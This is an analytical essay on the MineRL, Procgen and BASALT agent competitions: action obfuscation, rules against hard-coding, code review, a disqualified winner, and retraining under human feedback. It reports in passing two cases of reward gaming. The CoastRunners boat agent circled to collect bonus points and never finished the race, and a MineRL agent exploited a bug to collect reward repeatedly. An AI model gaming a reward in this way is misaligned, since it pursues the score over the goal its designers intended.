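A team could still work out what some action vectors do, because the organizers did not disguise the reward. Under the published scoring, the running total goes from 7 to 11 when a player who has collected the items in order makes a crafting table. A team could search the recordings for that moment, note the action vector, and paste it into its code. In round two, the organizers' changes to how actions are encoded should make the pasted vector useless. Code that searched the recordings by itself would find the new vector too, but a program that works out from data which action to take is already doing a simple kind of learning.

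Several teams used the reward as a substitute for the inventory. HelloWorld divided each episode into stages according to the reward so far and trained a separate sub-policy, a smaller agent, for each stage. Rabbits similarly used ten stages and trained a network to recognize the current one from the observation vector. The vector contains the inventory, so a large jump in it probably means that the player has just gained or used something. In 2021, WinOrGoHome gave such moments more weight when it trained its agent to imitate people. All these methods rely on knowledge of how Minecraft works, though they don't require knowing what any single number in the vector means.

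### How entrants got a short list of actions back

An agent that has to choose a vector of 64 continuous numbers twenty times a second has a hard search problem. The 2020 team NoActionWasted tried to train directly on these vectors and failed. Like many teams that year, it then grouped the recorded human actions with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each action vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The agent can then pick one centre from the list instead of choosing all 64 numbers itself.

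MineRL's *K-means exploration*, a tutorial, shows how little code this takes. It collects 100,000 action vectors from recordings of people chopping trees, groups them into about 30 clusters, and runs an agent that picks a cluster centre at random and repeats that action for four frames. Although the agent has learned nothing, it explores the game more sensibly than one that picks random vectors, because each of its actions resembles something people do. Each centre is an average of recorded vectors, and the average of points in a box is also in the box, so the last term of the loss makes it likely that every centre decodes to a legal action, though perhaps not one that anybody took.

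At least four of the nine best teams of 2020 clustered actions in this way. The four baseline programs that the organizers gave to participants all used K-means already, so Guss and colleagues are only partly right to present the technique as emerging because obfuscation had blocked hand-made simplifications. The organizers supplied it again in 2021. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021*, a notebook with an official baseline, clusters the actions before training an agent by behavioural cloning. The teams in second and third place that year also used K-means.

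Clustering automates part of what teams did by hand in 2019. Unlike that manual work, K-means runs again during retraining, using the organizers' recordings. If the vectors change, the clusters change with them, and the agent still gets a usable list of actions.

The list can have gaps, however, because k-means puts its centres where the data are dense, and some of the most important actions in Minecraft are rare. An action taken once in a full episode of 18,000 steps appears five or six times among 100,000 recorded actions, and k-means may merge it into a larger group. Clustering only the tree-chopping recordings from the tutorial would presumably produce no crafting actions. In *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, on AIcrowd's forum, karolisram (2021) reported that agents sometimes had no action for looking up. Such an agent can't raise its view after looking down.

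Teams dealt with this mainly by using more clusters. NoActionWasted used 150 and found that rare but important actions went missing with fewer, while michal_opanowicz used 120. MajiManji instead searched the recordings for actions that people take only a few times in total but in most episodes, a pattern that roughly fits crafting. Its agent then occasionally tried one of these at random. The team needed to know that a game like Minecraft has such actions, but not which vector meant "craft a pickaxe".

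Guss and colleagues write that obfuscation "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions and engineering features. This is plausible for action shaping in the narrow sense, where a person removes some actions from a named list. MajiManji's search is a borderline case, because a person designed it with crafting in mind but the program found the actions itself.

### Scores before and after obfuscation

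From 2019 to 2020, the average score of the nine best teams fell from 31.77 to 8.13 in round one, and from 25.84 to 16.42 in round two, after retraining.

The average of 16.42 is too high because almost half of the total behind it comes from a single entry with 72.51 points, which the organizers later disqualified for breaking the rules. Only seven teams scored above zero in that round, so the average over nine places already included two zeros. Replacing the disqualified score with a third zero lowers the average to about 8.4. The drop from 2019 is then about two-thirds instead of about a third, much closer to the drop in round one.

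Some of this drop probably came from losing the hand-made simplifications that teams used in 2019, but too many other things changed at the same time to attribute all of it to them. Teams could shape the agent's observations in 2019, but the 2020 rules barred them from engineering observations, actions or rewards by hand. Even if the data had been readable, the 2020 teams would have had to give up much of what worked the year before. The time limit also fell from six days to four, and the machines were different.

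The entrants were different too. Twice as many teams took part in 2020 (95 against 47), but they made fewer submissions (513 against 662), which Guss and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic. Some of the stronger teams entered that year's demonstrations-only track. But the organizers also gave the 2020 teams the code of the previous year's best entries, which should have raised scores.

The closest thing to a same-team comparison is between i4DS, which scored 40.80 in the second round of 2019, and NoActionWasted, which built on the i4DS entry and scored 12.79 in the second round of 2020. This is also a drop of about two-thirds. But NoActionWasted competed in the demonstrations-only track, while i4DS had combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so this comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale.

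The 2021 results are evidence that obfuscation did not cause the whole drop. The research track kept the obfuscated vectors and used a slower graphics card, yet X3 won with 76.97, above the best retrained score of 2019, 61.61. Based on the round two scores that Kanervisto and colleagues list, the nine best teams averaged between 15.5 and 17.2, about twice the corrected figure for 2020. The 2020 and 2021 competitions used the same kind of obfuscation, so either teams improved in some other way or better teams entered.

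Comparing the two 2021 tracks does not settle the question either. The top three teams averaged 479.3 in the open track, where the data were readable, and 48.5 in round one of the research track, but the open track also allowed scripts and unlimited training. A controlled test would retrain the same learning procedure under the same caps, once on the readable version and once on the obfuscated one. The organizers had both versions, but their published accounts do not include such a test.

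### What the vectors left exposed

Guss and colleagues concede two limits of their design. The first is that they did not obfuscate the image. They say that learning from pixels is a major open problem in the field and that they wanted teams to work on it. But this left visual rules such as X3's colour masks technically possible in the research track too, so the organisers had to rely on new textures and the written rules to counter them.

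The other limit is that everyone knew the game was Minecraft. A team that knows wood comes before stone, and stone before iron, will design an agent with a stage for each, even if the team cannot read the item names. The organizers recognized this in the popularity of hierarchical methods, in which a controller switches between sub-policies. Changing the textures or the action encoding does not prevent such a design from working, because the order of the stages remains the same. Guss and colleagues suggest also training each entry on a different game, with that game's actions and observations encoded in the same format, but the following year's MineRL Diamond contest did not adopt this.

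According to MineRL's *General Information*, most environments in later versions of the software now return only a 360-by-640-pixel image and accept actions with readable names such as "attack" and "back". Leaving out the inventory also stops programmers from writing a simple rule about planks, with no need for an encoder, but they can again choose actions by name.

### Games that nobody outside had seen

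The 2020 Procgen competition trained entries on other games. Its organizers left the actions and images readable and relied on four secret games. In the view of Mohanty and colleagues, MineRL tested whether an algorithm could cope with a changed version of one task, while Procgen tested whether it could handle a range of tasks.

New levels expose an agent that has memorized the old ones, but not one that relies on a rule that holds throughout a game. In CoinRun, one of the public games, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, so "keep moving right" is as useful on a new level as on an old one. But a rule made for CoinRun would help on a secret game only by luck. The team zero noticed that every Procgen game has actions that are never useful in that game. A team could delete those by hand for each public game, but not for a game it had never played.

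How much this mattered depended on how heavily the secret games counted toward the score. They made up half the score in the first two rounds, and in round one that half came from a single game, caterpillar. The organizers weighted it heavily in round one to encourage participants to submit training code. In the final evaluation, all 20 games counted equally, so the secret games' share fell to a fifth.

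That change would have helped an entry that used game-specific rules to play every public game perfectly but scored zero on every secret game. Such an entry could get at most 0.5 in the first two rounds but would get 0.8 in the final, more than TRI's winning 0.77 in the sample-efficiency track. It would first have had to reach the final ten with its 0.5, so most of the protection against such entries came from the earlier rounds.

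Teams could also indirectly tune their submissions to the secret games as the contest went on. Caterpillar was used from round one to the final, and the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions in total. Teams never saw the game, but they could keep changes that improved their score and drop the others.

Knowledge that applies to the whole family of games passes this check easily. For example, TRI subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever its agent did nothing. This is reward shaping based on a person's judgment that standing still is usually a mistake, and it is likely to help in almost any Procgen game, including one the team has never seen.

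## Rules, code review and the hard-coding that got through

A penalty for standing still helps in almost any Procgen game, so training on secret games doesn't discourage teams from adding one. The MineRL organizers tried to ban this kind of help in their rules. They defined hard-coding mostly through examples, and a committee read the teams' code to check that they had complied.

### Pairs of examples

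The 2019 rules, which an entrant copied into the forum thread *Competition rules*, required each team to train its model "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge". No part of the model could be a policy specified by hand. Since people can disagree about what "heavily" means, the organizers added examples in pairs.

A team could not give its agent a bonus for approaching tree-like objects, but it could give a "curiosity reward" for reaching situations the agent had not met before. Both add to the rewards the game provides and get the agent to explore. However, the tree bonus relies on a fact about Minecraft, that progress starts with wood, while a program can calculate a curiosity reward in the same way for any game.

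The other pair concerned agents made of several sub-policies. A team could train a controller to choose among them, but could not write the choice by hand, for instance by switching sub-policies once the agent has a certain item. Milani and colleagues give switching based on the number of logs collected as another forbidden example. A trained controller might well switch at the same moment as a hand-written one. The two agents would behave identically and get the same score, so a reviewer would have to read their code to see that one had broken the rules.

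The examples left many cases open, so entrants asked about them. In 2019, jonchuang wanted to subtract points when the agent died, and raised this in *What is considered an internal reward?* Brandon Houghton, one of the organizers, refused because this would be reward shaping based on how the episode ended. He added that the agent didn't need the penalty. All the rewards in ObtainDiamond are positive and a dead agent earns nothing more, so maximizing total reward already favors staying alive.

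The organizers were more permissive in other answers in the thread. They let teams multiply all rewards by a constant, which helps because rewards ranging from 1 to 1,024 can make training unstable. Teams could also ignore the end-of-episode signal in recordings of an easier task, getting an iron pickaxe, so that the agent would not learn to treat the pickaxe as the final goal. But the organizers warned that numbers calculated from data can still count as hard-coding if a team uses them to fix a policy or a controller. Otherwise a team could have gotten around the rule by having its program take a threshold from the recordings instead of typing it in.

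### Why hand-picked actions were legal in 2019

The 2019 rules did not mention changes to the list of actions. In the thread *Handling the action space*, an entrant pointed out that the organizers' own baseline programs made such changes, for example by keeping the agent sprinting at all times.

An organizer answered with a rule of thumb. A team could write a function modify_action(a), which changes the agent's chosen action *a* without looking at the current game state *s*, but not modify_action(s, a), which uses both. For example, a team could hard-code "always sprint", but not "craft planks when there is a log in the inventory", which depends on *s* and is a small hand-written policy.

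This gave teams a lot of freedom. They could delete an action, merge two actions or restrict the camera to one direction, because none of these changes depends on the state. The same entrant had also asked whether the code could attempt to craft at every step, and the reply did not address this directly. It seems legal by the rule of thumb, because the code never checks the inventory. Minecraft checks it, and nothing happens if the ingredients are missing, so the if-statement would be in the game instead of in the team's program. Milani and colleagues do not report that any team did this.

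### The rules without "heavily"

The 2020 rules, on AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* page, dropped the word "heavily" and required teams to train their models "without relying on human domain knowledge". The 2021 research track kept this wording. The organizers also added prohibitions, which probably mattered more to entrants than the dropped word. The table compares the three years, including what the organizers said on the forum and in their reports.

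| Practice | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 research track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity reward | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bonus for approaching tree-like objects | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Trained controller choosing among sub-policies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hand-written switch that depends on the inventory | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Removing or combining actions by hand | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
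| Hand-written image filter, such as an edge detector | Allowed as input to the agent | Banned | Banned |
| Acting only on every second step | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2020 ban on combined actions covered even "walk forward for 2 seconds". It would have excluded an entry like CraftRL's from 2019, whose controller chose among longer actions built from single ones. The rules also added a ban on any attempt to get around the obfuscation, and Guss and colleagues report that a team's code could not refer to what things in the game meant.

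The edge detector, a standard filter that picks out the outlines in an image, caused an argument. It contains no information about Minecraft. In the thread *Preprocessing rule*, an entrant complained that the ban excluded models of biological vision, since the brain's early visual stages detect edges without learning to.

A reply quoted another organizer, William Guss, on the intention behind the rules. He worried that teams would write movement detectors to work out what the obfuscated actions did, then script sequences of those actions. His test was whether a method would work at all on a game its designer knew nothing about, such as the strategy game StarCraft. An agent could have longer actions as long as a generic technique had extracted them from the data.

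The entrant disagreed, replying that nothing in machine learning is truly generic except random search. The entrant argued that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, already assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, and that an edge detector only takes this assumption one step further. The entrant proposed allowing anything that would at least run on other games with images. An organizer replied at the end of the thread that the team was discussing the question and that it was difficult to decide where to draw the line.

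The organizers settled this the following year with a broader rule. In 2020, teams could not use Minecraft-specific techniques or knowledge to process observations. The 2021 rules on AIcrowd banned all hard-coded processing of observations except stacking several frames. This is much easier to check, but it also bans general-purpose filters that would be just as useful in StarCraft.

The entrant was right that every method uses some human knowledge, so no team could have obeyed the later wording literally. The earlier wording, with "heavily", was closer to what the organizers could realistically hope for. Dropping the word made the rule easier to enforce, because a team could no longer argue that its shortcut was minor. The reviewers still had to judge which kinds of knowledge to tolerate.

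### Reading the code

Milani and colleagues report that reviewing the 2019 code by hand took the committee more working hours than expected. Only the rules on domain knowledge caused this trouble. The committee needed the review because round-one agents had not yet trained in the changed version of the game, so a hand-written rule would have worked perfectly and nobody could have detected it from the score.

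Entrants also asked many questions about the 2019 rules, in several places, and got no single complete answer. From 2020 the organizers published official answers in an FAQ, which overruled anything they had said informally. They also stopped letting teams keep their methods private apart from a short summary. Unless a publication was pending, every team now had to reveal its source code so that competitors could look for violations too.

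Obfuscation should have made the reviewers' work easier. In 2019 a program could legitimately mention logs or planks because the game supplied its data under those names, but from 2020 it had no reason to. A hard-coded list of 64 numbers would also look suspicious, since a person might have copied an action vector from the recordings. The organizers have not published review hours for the later years, so it is hard to say how much time obfuscation saved.

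Organizers can also spot a problem from the scores. In 2019 they found several entries with rewards that should have been impossible in ObtainDiamond. According to the forum post *Announcement*, older versions of the MineRL software contained a loop that let an agent collect reward repeatedly. The organizers announced that they would rerun the top entries that had used those versions, advised teams to retrain their agents, and gave every team five more submissions. An agent that learns to exploit such a loop contains no hard-coding, and retraining it on the faulty version would have reproduced its score, so someone had to notice that the score was too high.

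The 2021 BASALT rules, which an entrant quotes in *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference?*, forbade splitting a large dataset into files small enough to pass the automatic size limit, and relied on manual review to detect such splitting.

The 2020 rules set out two checks for doubtful cases. At the end of round one, the organizers would inspect the highest-scoring teams' code and use it to train new agents. If a new agent's scores were distributed differently from the uploaded agent's, they would contact the team, which could appeal. If the appeal failed, they would remove the entry and consider the next team. Comparing the scores could have exposed an agent trained outside the rules, even if the submitted training code showed no violation.

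The 2021 rules kept the inspection and the appeal but left out the comparison. Kanervisto and colleagues report that they checked the training and playing code by hand in both rounds. When they were unsure whether a team had broken a rule, they asked the team to explain. They disqualified teams that had broken rules but do not report how many.

Even a careful reader can't always tell from the code what knowledge the designer used. For example, a program that divides an episode into ten stages contains the same "10" whether the designer tried several numbers and kept the best or counted the items on the way to a diamond.

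### What passed in 2019

All nine of the top teams in 2019 reduced the set of actions their agents could choose from. The organizers had approved this in their ruling on modify_action before the entries came in, so it is not evidence that the reviewers missed anything. The organizers changed the rule the following year to stop the practice.

Even the entry that relied least on people used some hard-coding. The organizers gave karolisram a research prize for an entry based purely on reinforcement learning, with "no use of human priors", by which they seem to have meant that it learned nothing from the demonstrations. But the entry had a reduced set of actions, so a person had already decided which of the game's controls were worth learning.

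Guss and colleagues also criticise the 2019 teams for using "small, shaped subpolicies", which depended on the meaning of things in the game and worked badly when the game changed. They do not name the entries. Six of the nine top teams used some form of hierarchy, which the rules allowed if it was trained. Whether a sub-policy broke the rules depended on how much of its behaviour the designer had specified rather than left to training, and the wording of the 2019 rules was little help to reviewers in judging this.

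### The disqualified winner of 2020

In round one of the 2020 contest, the team cit-ec.de came fifth in the track for methods that learned only from demonstrations, with 6.40 points. In round two it moved to the main track, where the agent that the organizers trained from its code came first with an average of 72.51. HelloWorld came second with an average of 39.55.

According to Guss and colleagues, cit-ec.de wanted its agent to find important objects in images without labels. One network, the critic, learned from recorded play to estimate how much reward to expect from an image. A second network marked a region of the image. During training, the program cut the marked region out of an image with a high estimate and pasted it into one with a low estimate. The second network learned to choose regions that, when moved, lowered the critic's estimate for the first image and raised it for the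 second, and so it learned to mark tree trunks.

The organizers had planned to announce the winners on 23 February 2021 at a summit hosted by Microsoft Research, according to the forum notice *Winner Announcement during AI and Gaming Research Summit*. The report by Guss and colleagues still lists cit-ec.de first. Kanervisto and colleagues write in a footnote to their report on the 2021 contest that the original winner of 2020, with a score over 70, "was retroactively disqualified for breaking the rules". They don't name the team or the rule, but cit-ec.de's was the only 2020 entry that had scored above 70.

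No published reason for the disqualification turned up on the competition's pages or in its forum. The 2020 rules page does not mention the disqualification, and neither do the titles of the discussions AIcrowd lists for that year's contest. The description of the entry does not give a reason either.

This makes it difficult to judge the claim by Guss and colleagues that obfuscation had "completely prevented" action shaping and feature engineering. They made the claim while the disqualified entry was still at the top of their results. It is wrong if the team used either technique, but may still be right if the team broke a different rule.

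The case shows that an entry can pass retraining and still break the rules. The organizers had trained this one themselves, with limited samples and time, on private recordings and with newly encoded actions. A rule-breaking entry can still be "certifiably reproducible and resource-efficient", which is how Guss and colleagues describe the successful entries.

The timing of a review also matters. The 2020 rules scheduled the code inspection for the end of round one, but cit-ec.de changed tracks after that, so even a thorough reading of its round-one entry would probably not have covered the code that won. Kanervisto and colleagues reviewed both rounds in 2021, though they don't connect this with the disqualification.

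Leaving out the disqualified entry is reasonable, but it makes the progress from one year to the next look much larger. The 2021 winner scored 76.97, almost twice HelloWorld's 39.55, so Kanervisto and colleagues say that it beat the previous year's top solution by a large margin. Its score was only 6 percent higher than the disqualified entry's 72.51.

By 2022 the BASALT rules, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* page, explicitly allowed the organizers to disqualify a cheating team at any point, and compared late disqualifications to retractions by a scientific journal.

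### Stages marked by reward

Several permitted entries came close to breaking the rules in a similar way, by using the readable reward in place of the hidden inventory. A running reward total of 11 normally means that the agent has just made a crafting table, so "switch to another sub-policy when the total reaches 11" is almost the same instruction as "switch when the agent has made a crafting table". The rules banned hand-written switches of the second kind.

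In December 2020, michael-tanaka asked in the thread *Division of datasets based on reward* whether a team could divide the recordings by reward and train a separate sub-agent on each part. Houghton replied that this sounded like a hard-coded controller, because a person would choose the reward thresholds. A team could instead train a controller that took only the reward as input and chose among a fixed number of sub-policies. The 2020 rules also allowed an agent to learn how human actions vary with reward. The entrant then asked whether splitting the recordings with if-then rules was itself illegal, and the thread ends without an answer.

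HelloWorld's entry fell into this gap. The team divided each episode by reward, but it also trained a controller to choose a sub-policy at every step, as Houghton's reply required. The agent therefore learned what to do in each stage and when to change sub-policy. The designers supplied the idea that the task has stages and a way to divide the data by stage. They also tested at least six algorithms and chose the best one for each sub-policy, so the agent did not have to make that choice either.

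Rabbits trained a network to recognize the current stage, presumably on examples labelled using the reward thresholds. If so, the network learned to reproduce a division that a person had made, which is close to what the organizers warned about in 2019 when they said that learned numbers could still count as hard-coding. For its main-track entry, the team also gave most steps in the recordings an artificial reward equal to half the reward for completing the current stage. This comes close to reward shaping, although rewarding an agent for acting like the people in the recordings is a general technique.

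In MajiManji's entry, a "label encoder" converted the accumulated reward into a stage label, which the controller used to select a sub-policy. Guss and colleagues don't say whether the team trained any part of this conversion. If the encoder was a fixed table, it is hard to distinguish from the thresholds Houghton had objected to.

MajiManji's program also found rare but "necessary" actions in the recordings. The agent did not learn when to use them, because the controller picked them at random. If, hypothetically, the controller picked one of ten such actions on one step in a hundred, it would try each about 18 times in a full episode. That is plenty for making planks, which only requires a log. It helps less with a wooden pickaxe, because the agent has to craft a table, put it down and look at it before the attempt can succeed.

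### Less help from the designer

Other teams got some of the same benefits with less hard-coding. WinOrGoHome's 2021 research entry added the current reward to its network's observations to help the agent tell the stages apart. The network had to learn which differences in reward mattered. This was one of several changes to NoActionWasted's 2020 method that together raised the score from 12.79 to 22.97.

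JBR_HSE defined its stages by time rather than by reward. The team cut each recording into equal parts and trained one sub-policy to imitate each part. A controller then learned which sub-policy to use, and each chosen sub-policy ran for a fixed number of steps. The designers had to choose the number of parts and the length of each run, but neither cutting the recordings nor selecting sub-policies involves any fact about Minecraft, so the design easily passes Guss's StarCraft test.

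TRI's penalty for idling in Procgen is a different case, because the designers supplied only the judgment that doing nothing is bad, and the agent learned everything else about how to play. The MineRL rules banned rewards based on hand-written functions of the *state*. A penalty for idling depends only on the *action*, so a literal reading of the rules might have allowed it. A reviewer could still have rejected it as domain knowledge, much as Houghton rejected the equally general penalty for dying. It is also unclear how much the penalty helped. Mohanty and colleagues list it among TRI's settings, but the team made several other changes and credits one of them, rescaling the rewards, with a significant effect.

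| Entry | What the designers supplied | What the agent learned | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelloWorld, 2020 | Stages based on reward; the algorithm for each sub-policy | What to do in each stage; when to switch | 39.55 |
| Rabbits, 2020 | Ten stages based on reward; artificial rewards for recorded steps | What to do in each stage; how to recognize the stage | 5.16 |
| MajiManji, 2020 | Stages based on reward; the test for necessary actions; how often to try them | What to do in each stage | 2.49 |
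| WinOrGoHome, 2021 | Reward as an input; extra weight on sudden changes in the vector | When and how to change its behaviour | 22.97 |
| JBR_HSE, 2021 | The number of time slices; how long each choice lasts | What to do in each slice; which sub-policy to use | 10.33 |
| TRI, Procgen 2020 | A penalty of 0.1 for idling | How to play each game | 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

(Guss and colleagues give MajiManji's score as 5.16 in their text and 2.49 in their table. The higher figure is the same as Rabbits' score, so it is probably a slip.)

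HelloWorld scored nearly eight times as much as Rabbits, although both divided the task by reward. Knowing that Minecraft has stages was clearly not enough to score well, and most of the difference must have come from how the teams trained their sub-policies. This makes the organizers' tolerance of these designs easier to defend, since they left much for the agents to learn.

Choosing which demonstrations to learn from raised a similar problem. In 2021 an organizer told an entrant on AIcrowd's forum that research-track teams could make fine-grained selections of the data only if a trained network did the selecting. Yet SneakySquids removed below-average demonstrations before training and took third place. In 2020 NoActionWasted had kept only successful games, and BeepBoop had dropped the later stages because its agent never reached them. Perhaps a single cut by score did not count as fine-grained,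 since a designer who makes one judges which players are worth imitating without specifying how the agent should play.

### The track without these rules

In 2021, teams could hard-code freely in the open track, which the organizers called the intro track. Its winner, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.55 and collected 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, while the best retrained entry in the research track scored 76.97 and collected none.

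The winning score probably overstates the method's performance a little. WinOrGoHome reports an average above 560 at the end of training, and its best submission scored 645.55. Chance has a large effect on an average over 100 episodes when each diamond is worth 1,024 points. If the episodes are independent, a count of 21 diamonds has a standard error of about four, which corresponds to about 42 points in the average score.

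The gap between 645.55 and 76.97 does not measure the effect of hand engineering alone, because WinOrGoHome's agent also trained for about 2.5 billion frames, roughly three hundred times the research track's limit. The team chose the actions and rewards by hand, but the agent learned its behaviour.

The runner-up, X3, is better evidence of what scripting can do. Its hand-written behaviour tree covered everything except chopping trees and was built from several small programs. One attacked until the inventory changed or time ran out, another returned the camera to its starting angle, and another cleared all the ore nearby. The scripted stages needed no training frames. X3 scored 442.38 in the open track, almost six times its score of 76.97 after retraining in the research track.

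Kanervisto and colleagues report that X3's agent got an iron pickaxe in 70 percent of its runs and a diamond in 10 percent. Those rates would give an average of about 485 points, so they probably come from different runs than the official score, or the team rounded them up.

Six teams placed in the top ten of both the open track and round one of the research track. In both, the organizers scored agents that the teams had trained themselves, so retraining does not affect this comparison.

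| Team | Open track | Research track, round one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 61 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 6.5 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 32 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | 18 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | 4.7 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | 1.3 |

Every team did better without the restrictions, by factors ranging from 1.3 to 61. Part of the variation must come from how much effort each team put into each track and how much computing it used in the open one. The organizers had also given open-track teams a head start with baseline programs, one of which was only a fixed sequence of actions, while two others combined hand-written behaviour with learning.

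The effect of hand engineering is clearest in how far the agents got. In the research track, the share of episodes that reach each item drops sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while WinOrGoHome's open-track agent shows no such drop. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent first has to place a crafting table and face it. A programmer can script that sequence in a few lines, but an agent rarely gets to practise it.

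The 2021 NetHack Challenge, in which agents played an old dungeon game, had similar results. Its organizers allowed scripted actions outright, as one of them confirmed in the forum thread *Hardcoding "Elbereth"*. Kanervisto and colleagues note that agents built from hand-written rules beat the learning agents by a considerable margin.

Even a short script that got past the research-track code reviewers could have earned a high score. An agent that made a furnace and a stone pickaxe in every episode and then stopped would average 99 points, more than any retrained MineRL Diamond entry scored in three years.

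## Retraining when people judge the task

Reviewers had to approve any script a team used in MineRL Diamond, but the sister contest BASALT, held in 2021 and 2022, let teams script as much as they liked. The BASALT organizers still retrained leading entries, mainly to check that each uploaded agent came from the training code submitted with it. This check was harder than in the diamond contest because no program can score a BASALT agent and some methods need a person to answer questions while the agent trains.

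### Four tasks described in words

Each BASALT task consists of a Minecraft world, some starting items and a short description in English. In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and has to end the episode inside a cave. In MakeWaterfall, it starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and has to make a "beautiful" waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent sees when it ends the episode counts as the picture. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent has to build a pen beside a village house, with at least two animals of the same kind inside. In BuildVillageHouse, it has to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. In 2022, the time limits ranged from three minutes for FindCave to twelve for BuildVillageHouse.

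In the contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) chose tasks for which the game gives no reward and for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. They cite an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. They wanted teams to work instead on learning from human feedback, meaning any information people give about what they want, including demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

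A judge watches videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and picks the better one or calls a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turns many of these verdicts into a rating for each agent and an estimate of that rating's uncertainty. The organizers then convert each rating *x* to (*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, and average the results over the four tasks. Without the minimum of 1, tiny differences could decide the contest on a task where all the agents do about equally badly, as they did on the house task in 2021.

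These ratings only compare agents with each other, so retraining is hard to assess. A retrained diamond agent gets a score that anyone can compare with the old one, but a retrained BASALT agent has no score until people have judged its videos too. Milani and colleagues report that the 2021 judges called a draw in 80 percent of comparisons, so they could easily have missed a difference between a submitted agent and a somewhat worse retrained one.

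### What the organizers planned and what they did

Under the 2021 plan, retraining could only remove an entry, for instance if a team had used too much compute or read hidden game data and then submitted different training code that followed the rules. The organizers did not expect to run the training code of most entries.

AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the 2021 contest page, gave more detailed plans, and the 2022 rules changed some of them. The table compares these plans with what the organizers reported afterwards.

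| | Planned | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked, 2021 | The top ten | Entries in contention for a prize |
| Limits, 2021 | Four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback for all four tasks | The same |
| Uploaded files, 2021 | Delete any file over 30 MB | Not mentioned |
| Result, 2021 | Disqualify a team if its retrained agent is significantly worse | No disqualifications after retraining |
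| Entries checked, 2022 | The top three and other potential prize winners | The finalists |
| Limits, 2022 | Four days and ten hours, on hardware to be announced | Four days and ten hours, on 12 processor cores, 56 GB of memory and one K80 |
| Uploaded files, 2022 | Delete files over 30 MB; no more than 30 MB of a team's own data in total | Code inspected by hand for compliance with the 30 MB limit |
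| Result, 2022 | Disqualify a team if its agent is significantly worse without a legitimate reason | Not mentioned |

The organizers read the code and retrained the agents in each year, but they never published how many entries they checked. The number was probably small in 2021. Only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, so validating the top ten would have meant checking every team on the final leaderboard. Shah and colleagues describe checking only prize contenders, and three teams won all the prizes for submissions. For 2022, Milani and colleagues do not say how closely the retrained agents resembled the submitted ones.

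The 2022 rules limited a team's own data to 30 MB in total, so splitting a large dataset into small files gained nothing. The limit excluded the most valuable material, which was the organizers' demonstrations and OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) models, networks that had learned to play Minecraft from recorded play. One of these models could obtain a diamond in 20 percent of its episodes. Retraining a 2022 entry therefore tested how the team adapted a model that could already play Minecraft to a new task, and most of the learning had taken place before retraining began.

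AIcrowd's 2022 rules also let teams use other public models, on much the same terms as in MineRL Diamond. Teams could include small samples of other Minecraft recordings within the 30 MB limit.

### When training needs a person

Suppose a learning procedure shows a person two clips of its agent, and the person picks the one closer to a good waterfall. The procedure trains the agent on that choice, records new clips of the improved agent, and repeats the comparison. The clips therefore depend on what the agent has learned so far. When the organizers rerun the code, small random differences early on will lead to different clips, which nobody has compared.

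The team could save the answers from its own run and submit them with the clips. The answers would still be correct for the old clips, but they might not help the new agent. If the first agent kept walking away before pouring the water, many of the answers would be about that mistake. The second agent might instead pour the water in a ditch, which the saved answers would not cover. The clips would also bring behaviour from an earlier training run into one that is supposed to start from scratch.

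Feedback given before training starts avoids this problem because demonstrations and labels on a fixed set of images can be reused. KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, had people label 81,888 images from the recorded human play. Uncompressed, the images would take up about a gigabyte. But if the organizers' machine already has the recordings, as it would under the 2022 rules, a team only needs to upload the labels. At one byte per image for each of the team's 13 possible labels, these take up about 1 MB, so a 30 MB limit hardly restricts this type of feedback.

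The ten-hour limit apparently didn't restrict KAIROS's labelling either, which would have taken almost 23 hours at one image per second. The 2021 limit applied to feedback given during training, and the proposal encouraged teams to find additional sources of feedback, so labels made in advance seem not to have counted. A team could spend weeks labelling images beforehand, much as MineRL Diamond teams could tune their settings outside the sample cap.

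For live feedback, the organizers chose to use new people, contractors who would connect to the training machine over the internet and answer the program's questions. The training code had to open a window or a text prompt that any fluent English speaker could use after reading at most ten pages of instructions. A program might have to wait a few hours for an answer if no contractor was available immediately. It could keep computing during the wait, which did not count towards the four days.

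This last rule could have given programs a lot of extra computing time. AIcrowd gives the example of a program that asks for ten minutes of feedback every hour or so. Ten hours of feedback would take 60 such requests. If each one took two hours to answer, the program would gain 120 hours of uncounted background computing, more than the four days it was officially allowed. There is no sign that anybody exploited this.

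Using new people also changes what the rerun tests. The contest page warned that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well over a remote connection. If so, a method that needs new demonstrations from them would get worse data during retraining than it did during development, while a method that only needs them to compare videos would be affected less. Two careful people can also disagree about which waterfall is more beautiful. A retrained agent could therefore perform badly because of cheating, bad luck or a different person's feedback. The 2022 rules sensibly let a team offer a legitimate explanation, but this also makes the check less decisive.

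Another way out is to simulate the person. The proposal suggests this for testing code on a simpler Minecraft task, chopping trees, that does have a reward. The simulated judge prefers clip τ₁ to clip τ₂ with probability

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

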